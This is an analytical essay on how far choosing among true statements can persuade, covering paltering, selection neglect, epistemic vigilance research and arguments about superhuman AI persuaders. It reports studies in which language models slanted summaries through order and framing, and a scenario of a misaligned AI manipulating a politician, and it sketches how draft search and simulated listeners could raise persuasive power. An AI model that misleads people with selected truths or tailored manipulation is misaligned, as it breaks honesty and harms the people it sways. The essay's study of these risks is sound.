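# Epistemic Vigilance and the Limits of Persuasion with True Statements

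## How a choice among true statements can change a belief

Persuasion with true statements is the attempt to change what people believe or do without telling them anything false. For example, a barrister may call only the witnesses who help her client, and a charity may photograph only the one village where its wells still work. The jury and the donors may then believe something that the full evidence would not support, and checking whether each statement is true would not reveal the problem.

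How far a communicator can change a belief by choosing among true statements depends partly on the listener's *epistemic vigilance*, the mental mechanisms by which people judge whether to believe what others tell them. It also depends on how good the communicator is at finding true statements that will persuade the listener, and the best communicator may no longer be human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in written conversation.

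### Lying, paltering and truthful selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a lie can turn out to be true by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. Someone who sincerely passes on a mistake, on the other hand, has said something false but has not lied. A communicator who says only true things therefore meets a stricter standard than one who never lies.

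*Truthful selection* means saying only true things, but choosing which ones, and their order and emphasis, for their effect on the listener. *Paltering* is the narrower practice of using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a negotiator whose sales have grown for ten years but who expects them to be flat next year. To suggest that growth will continue, the negotiator says that sales have grown consistently over the last ten years. Saying "Sales will grow again next year" would be a lie. Staying silent about the forecast would leave the other side with whatever they already assumed, which the paper calls a lie of omission, a passive failure to disclose. Paltering differs from omission because the true statement itself creates the false belief.

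Suppose instead the negotiator expects growth to continue and picks the same sentence because it is the most impressive one available. This is still truthful selection, but it is not paltering, because the other side ends up with an accurate impression.

Writers define these terms differently. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) say a full lie requires an intent to deceive, literally false words, and a listener who ends up misled, while a successful palter lacks only the false words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a palter doesn't have to succeed, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. This usage is more useful for studying the limits of persuasion because it includes palters that the listener sees through. Some philosophers count any statement made to deceive as a lie, even if it is true. That choice matters for blame, but it doesn't change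 how paltering works.

A communicator can slant a set of true statements through order and wording as well as by leaving some out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language model set-ups 160 decision scenarios, each with three true facts in favour of some option and three against. Every model wrote two summaries of each scenario, one under neutral instructions and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even in the model with the largest shift, the balance moved by roughly one statement in every eleven scenarios. But every model put favourable facts earlier and used wording that favoured the goal, as "just $8,900" makes a price sound low. The models had little need to drop any facts, because six short ones fit easily into a summary. A communicator drawing on thousands of facts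 must leave nearly all of them out, so the choice of facts can have a much larger effect.

### What three favourable facts are worth

A small calculation shows how much a choice among true statements can change a belief. A listener is wondering whether a claim is true, for instance that a new way of teaching reading works. The probability the listener gives the claim before hearing any evidence is the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. The easiest way to calculate the posterior from the prior is to use odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To update, the listener multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

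Suppose there is a pool of separate facts bearing on the claim. Each fact is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A favourable fact drawn at random multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The communicator wants the listener to believe the claim. Whenever the pool contains at least three favourable facts, the communicator picks three of them at random and shows nothing else.

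A listener who assumes the three facts are a fair sample multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each one. The resulting odds are 3.375 to 1, a posterior probability of 77%.

A listener who knows the rule, and knows that the pool held ten facts, has to consider how likely this communicator was to have three favourable facts to show. That chance is 98.8% if the claim is true and 83.3% if it is false. The ratio is only 1.19, so the posterior is about 54%. With thirty facts in the pool, the communicator can almost always find three whether the claim is true or false, so the display provides almost no evidence for the claim.

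| Facts in the pool | Chance of three or more favourable, claim true | Same chance, claim false | Odds multiply by | Informed listener moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 3.375 | 77% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 2.15 | 68% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 83.3% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.00005 | 50.001% |

If the communicator has only three facts to choose from, the informed listener reaches the same posterior as the trusting one. The trusting listener's mistake, then, is to react as though the communicator had shown every fact it had. Treating selected evidence as a fair sample is called *selection neglect*. An informed listener can also learn when the communicator fails to produce the facts. If a communicator with ten facts cannot find three favorable ones, the listener's posterior should fall to about 7%.

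The gap widens when the communicator shows more facts. Suppose the claim is false and twelve of the thirty facts in the pool are favourable, which is the average number. Someone who saw all thirty would give the claim an 8% probability, while someone who saw only the twelve favourable ones and took them for a fair sample would give it 99%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrated the underlying point with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two cases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be "almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

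Zack M. Davis worked out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). In both, the speaker reports that flips four, six and nine came up heads. If the speaker always reports those three flips, whatever they show, the odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, or about 6%.

Davis adds that with enough flips, a partial reporter whom the listener believes to be impartial "can make you believe anything she wants without ever telling a single lie". Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will yield about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, giving the reporter plenty to quote. The argument depends on both a large number of flips and misplaced trust. In Davis's account, a listener who knows the reporting rule and reasons correctly is never misled by it. Picked evidence is still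 informative when the listener knows that someone picked it, as the 54% in the table shows, and Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes.

Real listeners fall between these two. They seldom know the size of the pool or the rule, but they often know when a speaker is trying to sell them something.

### What "convince anyone of anything" could mean

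How much can a communicator influence a listener by choosing well among true statements, and does the listener's own checking limit that influence? The *ceiling* is the largest change in belief or conduct that a communicator could produce. One stubborn person is enough to refute the most dramatic claim about machine persuasion, that a capable enough system could convince anyone of anything. But that claim combines several others, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

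The word "anyone" can mean an average audience, a few responsive people, or one particular person. A political campaign cares about its effect on an average audience, and a shift of a few points may be enough. A persuader who can write to a million people and keep talking only to those who respond needs a large effect on very few of them. Someone who wants a particular official to sign a particular document cannot choose a more receptive person, but can put every effort into studying that official. The limit on persuasion can therefore be low for an average audience but high for some individuals, and a high average limit does not show that everyone can be persuaded.

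The word "anything" also covers both open questions and beliefs that people hold firmly or can check for themselves, which are harder to shift. The three facts that moved a trusting listener from 50% to 77% would move one who started at 1% only to about 3%. The arithmetic alone doesn't make firm beliefs immune, since all twelve favourable facts from the pool of thirty would move the same 1% listener to 57% if the listener kept treating them as a fair sample. The formula doesn't predict whether anyone would keep doing so while hearing one surprising fact after another in support of something they think absurd, because that depends on psychology.

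A communicator may also be free to choose which claim to argue for. Someone who wants a friend to turn down a job doesn't need the friend to believe any particular claim about it. If the commute is long, the last two managers left within a year, and the pension is poor, the communicator can use whichever of these points matters most to the friend. The ceiling could be far higher for a claim chosen because the facts favour it than for one fixed in advance, and convincing the friend of that one claim could be enough to get the outcome the communicator wants.

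A person can move twenty points on a questionnaire without acting any differently. Giving away money, changing a vote or leaving a religion involves a sacrifice, and the prospect of making it gives people a reason to examine what they have heard more carefully. Small actions, however, can be easier to obtain than a change of belief, since people often sign things without having made up their minds.

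A fifteen-minute experiment doesn't measure the effects of years of contact, which can make persuasion easier or harder. Over years, a communicator can supply far more facts than in one conversation, learn what works on a particular listener and build trust. But the listener can also hear from other people, see how earlier advice turned out and notice that the communicator's news always supports the same conclusion.

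The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combined several of these meanings in a single safety threshold. As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, it rated persuasion as "Critical" if a model's content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests. Meeting the threshold required persuading nearly everyone of things they would resist, and success was measured by their actions. The threshold applied whether or not the content was true. A system could fall well short of it and still swing an election or change one official's mind. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* later moved persuasion risks out of the framework and into other policies.

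There are two broad views on how far true statements can persuade people. One expects a low limit because listeners guard against being misled. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communicators benefit most from choosing whatever information will produce the effect they want, and that communication could not have stayed worthwhile for listeners unless humans had also evolved ways to guard against being misinformed. Those who expect a low limit infer that even a cleverer communicator has to get past these checks, and that true statements from a source with suspect motives will have only a limited effect on what people believe.

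The opposing position starts from what the communicator can do. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that AI will far exceed human powers of persuasion within our lifetimes, though it does not assume that such systems will say only true things. The argument about true statements adds the idea of a *superhuman predictor*, a system that forecasts how a given person will react to a given message much better than any human could. With enough true statements to search through, the system would find some that this person's checks let pass, and could use them to lead the person to almost any belief.

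## The case for a limit: how people check sources and claims

The case for a limit begins with an evolutionary argument. In *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that communication lasts within a species only if both speakers and listeners gain from it in the long run. If listeners lost by listening, natural selection would favour those who paid no attention, and speakers would soon have nobody to influence.

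Some animals solve this problem with signals that are hard to fake. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who worked with Sperber on the 2010 paper, described one in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Certain gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs. An old or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can take the jumping as a sign that the gazelle would outrun them. Speech offers no such guarantee, because an injured man can say "I'm a fast runner" as easily as an athlete can.

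Sperber set out what each side gains or loses from a single message:

| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is truthful | Both gain | Speaker wastes effort, listener gains nothing |
| Speaker is untruthful | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker wastes effort, listener gains nothing |

The speaker's results are the same in both rows because they depend only on whether the listener believes the message. In Sperber's account, speakers therefore choose whether to express or withhold a message based on the effect it would have. Truthful selection is the same choice, limited to true messages. The table has no row for true statements that mislead, but a listener who trusts one can end up as badly off as a listener who trusts a lie.

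Neither speakers nor listeners have a policy that always works. Listeners would attract deceivers if they trusted everyone, but would miss everything other people know if they trusted nobody. Sperber concludes that they do best by adjusting their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. They still need to do this with people they deal with repeatedly. In many repeated games, a player can deter a partner from cheating by refusing to cooperate after a betrayal. But every speaker knows things that nobody else knows, if only about herself, and a listener who cuts her off loses that information, so people keep listening to spouses, colleagues and politicians who have lied to them.

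People communicate constantly despite the risk, so Sperber and colleagues inferred that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians pass close to strangers without fear because everyone casually watches where the others are going and looks more closely when somebody behaves oddly. People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal, as long as they don't trust blindly.

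### The four checks

Listeners can check the communicator (*source vigilance*) or the message (*content vigilance*). To check a communicator, they judge whether she has accurate information (competence) and whether she means to share it with them (benevolence).

People judge competence partly by working out who was in a position to know. A friend who had dinner with Anna last night is a better source on Anna's health than someone who hasn't seen her for a year. People also use track records. In a 2004 experiment, Fabrice Clément and colleagues showed children one puppet that answered questions correctly and another that gave strange answers. The four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer what the reliable puppet said.

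A speaker's benevolence depends on their interests, both immediate and long-term. Mercier points out that even a brother isn't worth believing when he advises you to fold at poker. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer the testimony of a kind communicator to that of a mean one. Children don't understand that what a known liar tells them is false until they are about four.

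A listener can also check a claim against existing beliefs. Understanding a sentence already brings some relevant background knowledge to mind, and Sperber and colleagues argue that the listener uses the same knowledge to test the claim, so the test takes little extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so the two beliefs clash. If you don't trust Lucy, you can ignore her. If you trust her and were only guessing about Gil's job, you can drop the guess. If you are confident in both Lucy and your belief about Gil's job, you have to think consciously about which to give up.

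Speakers can get past this check by giving arguments. Sperber notes that even a known liar could convince an audience of a mathematical truth by giving a proof the audience can follow. He and Mercier later argued that human reasoning evolved mainly so that speakers could persuade wary listeners and listeners could tell good arguments from bad ones. The theory could explain why people look mostly for reasons that support what they already think. If each side of a disagreement finds the best case for its own view and examines the other side's critically, the group can reach a good answer with less work than if everyone searched for reasons on both sides.

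Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show that people believe first and check later. Participants read made-up definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it as true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what the words meant. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. People apparently do check claims, but they put in less effort when the answer doesn't seem to matter.

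### Mercier's argument that people are too distrustful

Mercier developed the theory for a wider audience in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks human listeners became more open to communication as they evolved, rather than starting out gullible and slowly learning to resist better deceivers. Chimpanzees, he told 80,000 Hours, generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. If the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was similar, human listeners started out closed too. Vigilance made it possible for them to become more open, since listeners can safely accept much information only if they can reject bad information. Mercier therefore renamed epistemic vigilance "open vigilance".

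This account predicts that good reasons will change people's minds. As evidence, Mercier cites laboratory work with short logical and mathematical puzzles. Most people are confident in a wrong answer at first, yet they switch quite easily when someone explains the correct one. Without an explanation, people are more cautious. If someone estimates the length of the Nile and then hears the estimate of an equally well-informed stranger, it would be sensible to split the difference, but on average people move only about a third of the way. When the two can talk, the one who knows more tends to have more influence.

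Mercier expects that when vigilance fails, it is mostly because people reject things they should have accepted. Advertisements and political broadcasts give their audiences little evidence that the sender is competent, obvious reasons to suspect the sender's motives, and no time for a proper argument. People then judge the message by whether it fits what they already think, which he believes is why mass persuasion achieves so little. In his view, people who are hesitant about vaccines or think an election was stolen have usually heard the accurate account and rejected it.

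That last point is weaker than it looks, because someone who rejects the accurate account of vaccine safety often also accepts an inaccurate one. The same mistake then counts as too much distrust of doctors or too much trust in somebody else, depending on which belief one describes. Mercier answers that many such beliefs are "reflective", meaning that people hold them sincerely but rarely act on them. For example, people who claim that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks say so in public without apparent fear of the CIA. He argues that people are less vigilant about such beliefs because being wrong does them little harm. If so, a persuader could find it much easier to change what people say they believe than what they do.

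### What this means for a persuader who says only true things

A listener checks a claim against what she already believes, and some of those beliefs are wrong. If a true statement contradicts a false belief she holds firmly, she can reject it as easily as a lie. Keeping to the truth helps a persuader most when the listener can confirm the facts or already partly knows them.

The theory also predicts that persuasion will work much better for some claims than for others. When the facts strongly favour a conclusion and the listener can follow the argument, even a speaker she distrusts may change her mind completely. When the facts don't strongly favour it, the persuader has to rely on weaker arguments, which a critical listener may see through, or on trust, which a visible motive undermines.

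But caution alone doesn't limit how far a listener can be persuaded. Suppose a listener gives each fact only a third of its proper weight, by analogy with the Nile experiment. In the earlier example, where each favourable fact multiplied the odds by 1.5, three facts would move her from 50% to 60% instead of 77%. Twelve facts would still take her to 84%, and thirty to 98%. With a fixed discount, the persuader just needs more facts. Her confidence will stop rising only if she discounts later facts more heavily, or realises that the persuader would have found favourable facts whether or not the claim was true.

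When Mercier discussed AI in the interview, he argued for a limit based on people's scarce attention, not their vigilance. He thought that even a much more persuasive system would face this limit, since hardly anyone reads a book-length argument and those who do often have strong views already. He allowed that personal tailoring could bring real gains. He suggested that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could answer each reader's objections in person, but that people don't have time for many such conversations. This argument is reasonable for an average audience, but much weaker for one chosen person who already spends an hour a day talking to the system.

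### How well people detect lies

People are not good at spotting liars, though one might expect them to be if they evolved to guard against deception. In the usual experiment, participants watch videos of strangers and judge whether each is lying. *The Evolution of Testimony* (Michaelian, 2013) reports that Aldert Vrij's 2008 survey of this research puts average accuracy at 54.25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

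If a judge correctly identifies 54% of lies and 54% of truths, her verdicts are very weak evidence. When she says someone is lying, the odds of a lie rise by a factor of 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. If one statement in ten is a lie, her verdict raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 11.5%.

Lies are hard to detect partly because liars give few reliable signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Vrij reviewed 46 studies that tested this belief. Five found that liars looked away more than people telling the truth, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship. People also tend to assume that others are honest, so their accuracy depends heavily on what share of the statements they hear are true. If nine in ten statements were true, someone who believed all of them would be right nine times out of ten.

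Even the four points above chance may reflect little skill. Michaelian favours an explanation by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, in which a few people lie so badly that almost anyone can tell. Suppose eight statements in every hundred are easy to judge and the rest are guesswork. Judges would get those eight right and half of the other 92, for a score of 54 percent.

Michaelian argues from this evidence that communication stays reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes only a little. Lying is hard because the liar has to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth that comes naturally to mind and watch how the listener reacts. Most people also feel bad about lying, and anyone who gets a reputation for it loses influence. Because these deterrents keep lies rare, listeners can believe most of what they hear and look closely only when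 something seems odd.

Michaelian also questions the experiments with children. The experimenters usually told the children in advance which puppet was mean or unreliable, or let them see it make mistakes. Such experiments show that children use information about a bad source once they have it, but not that they can identify a bad source for themselves.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replied that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. Similarly, a shop may have few thefts because its customers know about the cameras rather than because they are honest. Sperber and colleagues had already accepted that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, but they think it is more important to match trust to the person, the topic and the situation. Participants watching a video of a stranger have little chance to do this.

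The two sides disagree partly about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies afterwards, from physical evidence or from other people, and that the prospect of discovery discourages lying. But he counts only detecting a lie at the time as vigilance. If checking up later and avoiding known liars also count, part of his explanation of what discourages lying supports Sperber. The mental effort and guilt of lying don't support Sperber, because they would discourage liars even if listeners never checked anything.

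In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks honesty or competence. He argues that the poor lie-detection scores are not caused by laboratory conditions, citing a 2014 analysis by Hartwig and Bond which found that lies were about equally detectable across settings, whether or not the speakers were students and however motivated they were. Shieber proposes replacing epistemic vigilance with what he calls "Machiavellian vigilance", which responds to qualities other than truth. Some everyday behaviour fits this proposal. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* observes that a person who insists homeopathy cured a cold may still demand proper evidence before buying a dishwasher. The essay suggests that people often share and react to claims to show whose side they are on, which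 would make accuracy secondary.

The lie-detection figure matters less for truthful selection than the dispute over what keeps speakers honest, because even a listener who caught every lie would find nothing wrong with a persuader who tells none. Most of the deterrents on Michaelian's list apply to liars. Someone who selects truths doesn't need to invent events, and anyone who checks her statements later will find them accurate. If those deterrents are what has kept communication reliable, they restrain her much less. Michaelian's objection is therefore more serious for a limit on persuasion with true statements than for the reliability of ordinary conversation.

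### A communicator unlike any in the past

According to the evolutionary argument, listening must have benefited our ancestors on average, across all the speakers they met. This could be true even if rare speakers did great damage. Suppose an ordinary message gives a listener one unit of benefit, and a message from an exploiter does 99 units of harm. Listening still benefits the listener on average as long as fewer than one message in a hundred comes from an exploiter. If the harm rises to 999 units, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. Evolutionary stability limits the total harm from all exploiters, but it doesn't limit how much any one of them could sway a particular person.

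Sperber noted in 2001 that the rule of mutual benefit has exceptions, especially in communication between species. For example, a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. Feeding whatever begs in the nest usually serves warblers well, because the chick is usually theirs. The cuckoo exploits this response without benefiting the warbler. A superhuman predictor would also come from outside the population in which human vigilance evolved. The comparison shows that an outsider can exploit a generally useful response, but it doesn't prove that such a system could lead people to any conclusion whatsoever.

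Mercier accepts that people now hear very different messages from those their ancestors heard, but thinks the resulting errors are modest. He draws a comparison with diet, where cheap, tempting food is everywhere but even most overweight people exceed their calorie needs by only about 10%, by his rough estimate. But a small daily excess can add up to a large change in weight over several years, and a steady small bias in what someone hears could build up in the same way. The comparison also doesn't cover messages tailored to one person, since the food industry doesn't design each meal around everything a particular person has eaten before.

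People might also learn to protect themselves. Mercier agreed with his interviewer that people would mostly stop changing their minds if nobody could tell which sources to trust. But they would first have to notice the problem, which is harder when a persuader says only accurate things. People tend to discover lies when a statement turns out to be false, and Mercier's argument relies on sources losing their reputation when they get facts wrong.

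Sperber and colleagues give an example of how communicators can turn a listener's own checks on content to their advantage. Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so outright. Instead, she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can confirm the visits and see how they support her conclusion, so he may come to agree.

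Now suppose Barbara also knows that Steve goes to New York to look after his sick mother. Her sentence is still true and consistent with everything Andy knows, and the inference is still sensible. Andy could avoid the mistake only by thinking of another reason for the visits, and nothing in the sentence prompts him to look for one. Understanding a sentence brings to mind only a small part of what a person knows, and a skilled communicator can influence which part.

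Arguing with others normally helps bring out missing facts. Sperber and colleagues expect one-sided reasoning to work well when people who disagree share an interest in finding the right answer, because each supplies what the others left out. They warn that reasoning becomes hazardous when nobody dissents. A person alone with one persuader hears only one side, unless she already knows the missing facts or looks for them. Hearing the same claim from many people does not always solve this problem. Sperber and colleagues concede that vigilance is "short-sighted" about ideas that spread through whole populations, since people seldom notice when several sources are repeating one original.

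Others who doubt that people are gullible also accept that selected evidence can mislead. Mercier told his interviewer that writers of clever political books already make persuasive but misleading arguments by reporting evidence selectively. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical of alarm about misinformation, says in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works* that even perfectly rational people can reach false beliefs if they see only selected evidence.

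The listener's best remaining defence is to judge the speaker's benevolence. A buyer who knows that Joan is selling the print can ask what she hasn't mentioned, or get a second opinion from another dealer. The buyer can do this even if everything Joan says is true, but has to know that she is selling. A persuader with a less obvious interest may never arouse suspicion, and every accurate statement improves the persuader's record. People, like the children with the puppets, are more likely to believe sources that have been right before, so a long run of carefully chosen truths could make the listener less guarded.

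## The case against a limit: a predictor that searches for the right truths

People who don't expect a low limit on persuasion think that even the best human persuaders achieve only a small part of what is possible, because they have too little data. A salesman may have a few thousand serious conversations in his career, and he rarely learns why one failed. Raising a doubt, dropping the subject and returning to it a week later might work on one kind of person and irritate another, and no human could run enough trials to learn which is which. A system that talks with millions of people could look at thousands of cases in which it had tried the same approach on similar people.

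In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside list other advantages AI systems have over human persuaders. An AI system can write many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive, much as a politician with a team of speechwriters picks the best speech. It doesn't get tired or lose patience. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see him every few months, while an AI system can check in as often as works best. Burtell and Woodside also suggest that AI might persuade less well than humans because it has no body language and no first-hand experience of, say, the restaurant it recommends, and because many people distrust new technology.

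Human persuaders also differ in whom they can reach. A preacher, a car dealer and a cult leader each fail with most people, but perhaps most people would give in to somebody. A system that could imitate all of them, and knew which style to use on each listener, would then be superhuman without inventing any new technique. The gain depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. If each of fifty persuaders could convince 5% of people, independently of the others, at least one of them could convince 92%, but if the same 5% fall for all fifty, combining them gains nothing. We can't settle this from the careers of famous persuaders, because their followers partly chose them.

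AI systems already beat expert humans at persuasion in written conversation, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that the humans could match them only when researchers artificially constrained the AI. Sceptics reply that AI may not become much more persuasive than this. Persuading others has long helped people survive and reproduce, so natural selection has probably refined it far more than, for example, mathematical ability. But natural selection could only improve what one brain can do with one lifetime of experience, and could not give anyone a record of a million conversations to learn from.

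### From prediction to belief

These arguments don't require the persuader to be truthful. A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, comes closer to the truthful case. Its author suspects that persuasion often needs no lies, only highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, but admits to offering little support for this. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

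1. There is a vast number of true facts bearing on almost any question.
2. How a person reacts to a fact depends on what she knows, values and has already heard, so a system that knew enough about her could forecast her reaction.
3. Different facts, in different orders, would leave her with different beliefs, and the system can search through the possibilities before it speaks.
4. Some sequence of true facts will therefore lead her to the belief the system wants.

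A thousand facts would give a predictor plenty to choose from, since there are about 10³⁰ ways to pick ten of them and put them in order. No system could examine all of these sequences, but a predictor could choose one fact at a time and revise its forecast after each reply.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because being able to predict something doesn't always make it possible to change it. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but can't move it, and even a perfect predictor might find that nothing will change a person's mind. However many true facts there are, none will persuade an ordinary adult that one plus one is three. The essay's author doesn't expect AI to do that either, but does expect it to get most people to do something "slightly crazy". For example, a politician might turn against a loyal adviser.

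In the essay, the politician's AI makes a false accusation and backs it with a mixture of real and invented evidence. A truthful system could do much of this with real evidence alone. Almost any adviser has missed meetings, made wrong forecasts and drawn written complaints from constituents. The system could tell the politician about all of these and none of the adviser's successes.

A listener who knew what the system could do would have a reason to resist its arguments. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that widespread, highly persuasive AI arguments would undermine the justification for beliefs that people form through argument. As with the pool of thirty facts, a convincing case is hardly evidence if the system could have produced one for any conclusion. But a listener who discounts the system's arguments for this reason also loses the benefit of the good ones.

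If a listener doesn't discount what she hears, the benefit of predicting which true message will persuade her most depends on how much the messages differ in their effects. If they all move her by about the same amount, the prediction helps little.

### How much a larger search gains

The gain depends on how many messages a persuader searches and how well it forecasts their effects. In an example with invented numbers, a persuader drafts many truthful messages for one listener. The average draft would move her 5 points towards a claim on a 100-point scale. The drafts' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds would move her between 3 and 7 points. On average, the best of 100 drafts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

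The persuader has to choose a draft by forecasting its effect. The expected gain from searching is therefore multiplied by the correlation between the forecast and the actual effect, which is 0 if the forecast is useless and 1 if it is perfect. With a correlation of 0.3, picking the most promising of a million drafts gains 0.3 × 4.9 × 2, or about 2.9 points, on top of the average 5.

| Number of drafts | Best draft, in standard deviations above the mean | Effect with correlation 0.3 | Effect with correlation 0.6 | Effect with perfect forecast |
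|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.9 points | 6.8 points | 8.1 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.5 points | 8.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.9 points | 8.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 7.9 points | 10.8 points | 14.7 points |

Under these assumptions, improving the forecast increases the effect more than adding drafts does. With a correlation of 0.3, going from a hundred drafts to a million adds only 1.4 points, while a perfect forecast with a hundred drafts adds 3.5. But even a perfect forecast and a million drafts produce only about three times the effect of an average message, far short of leading someone to almost any belief.

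In the same model, a *truth constraint*, a requirement that the persuader use only accurate claims, might reduce the persuader's effect slightly. If one draft in a thousand were accurate, a million drafts would still include a thousand accurate ones, and with perfect forecasts the effect would fall from 14.7 points to 11.5. It would fall further if the most persuasive drafts tended to be inaccurate.

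The result also depends heavily on the spread. If the standard deviation were 10 points instead of 2, the best of a million drafts would move the listener by 54 points. But nearly a third of ordinary drafts would push her the wrong way, so careless persuaders would often weaken their own case.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 political advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by a small but meaningful amount, and common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which would do best. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. Human forecasts therefore leave room for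 improvement, but even a perfect forecast would help only a limited amount with advertisements of this kind, because the differences between them are small.

These are average effects across an audience, though. A fact that matters greatly to one viewer but not to the others hardly changes the average, so the spread for a single person could be much wider.

Larger AI models have brought similarly slow gains. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose only with the logarithm of model size, and the best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from being coherent and staying on topic, which leaves little to gain once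 a model does both reliably. But the models wrote fixed messages for a general audience, so the experiment didn't test how well they could predict an individual.

### What would make the search more powerful

If the effects of truthful messages follow a bell curve, almost none of the messages are extreme. A predictor would gain much more from searching if a few truthful messages had enormous effects. For example, a man who relies on one financial adviser might be greatly affected by learning that a regulator once banned the adviser for fraud. If one draft in ten thousand has this kind of effect, a hundred drafts have a 1% chance of including one, while a million drafts will include about a hundred.

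If the chance of an effect larger than some size is inversely proportional to the cube of that size, the best of a million drafts would be about 22 times as powerful as the best of a hundred, at least until the listener reached the end of the scale. Under the bell curve, it would be only about twice as far above the average. An experiment that compares a few dozen messages would probably miss the rare powerful ones.

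A persuader might miss them too, because rare cases provide few examples to learn from. It could get around this by testing drafts on a simulation of the listener. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested how realistic such simulations are. An ordinary language model playing the listener scored about 65 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people. A simulation that explicitly tracked several connected beliefs and updated their probabilities after each message scored 81.

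Another language model gave these scores by reading the conversations and the reported beliefs. A high score therefore means the simulated listener seemed human to that model, which is easier to achieve than predicting what a particular person will do. A naive persuader also moved the ordinary simulation too easily. Anyone who used it to search a million drafts would tend to pick the ones that exploited its mistakes, and these might have no effect on a real person.

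Small effects can also build up over many turns. For the trusting listener who starts at 1%, ten facts that each multiply her odds by 1.5 raise her probability to 37%. If better forecasting lets the persuader find facts that each double her odds, ten of them raise it to 91%. Both figures assume that she doesn't grow more suspicious along the way.

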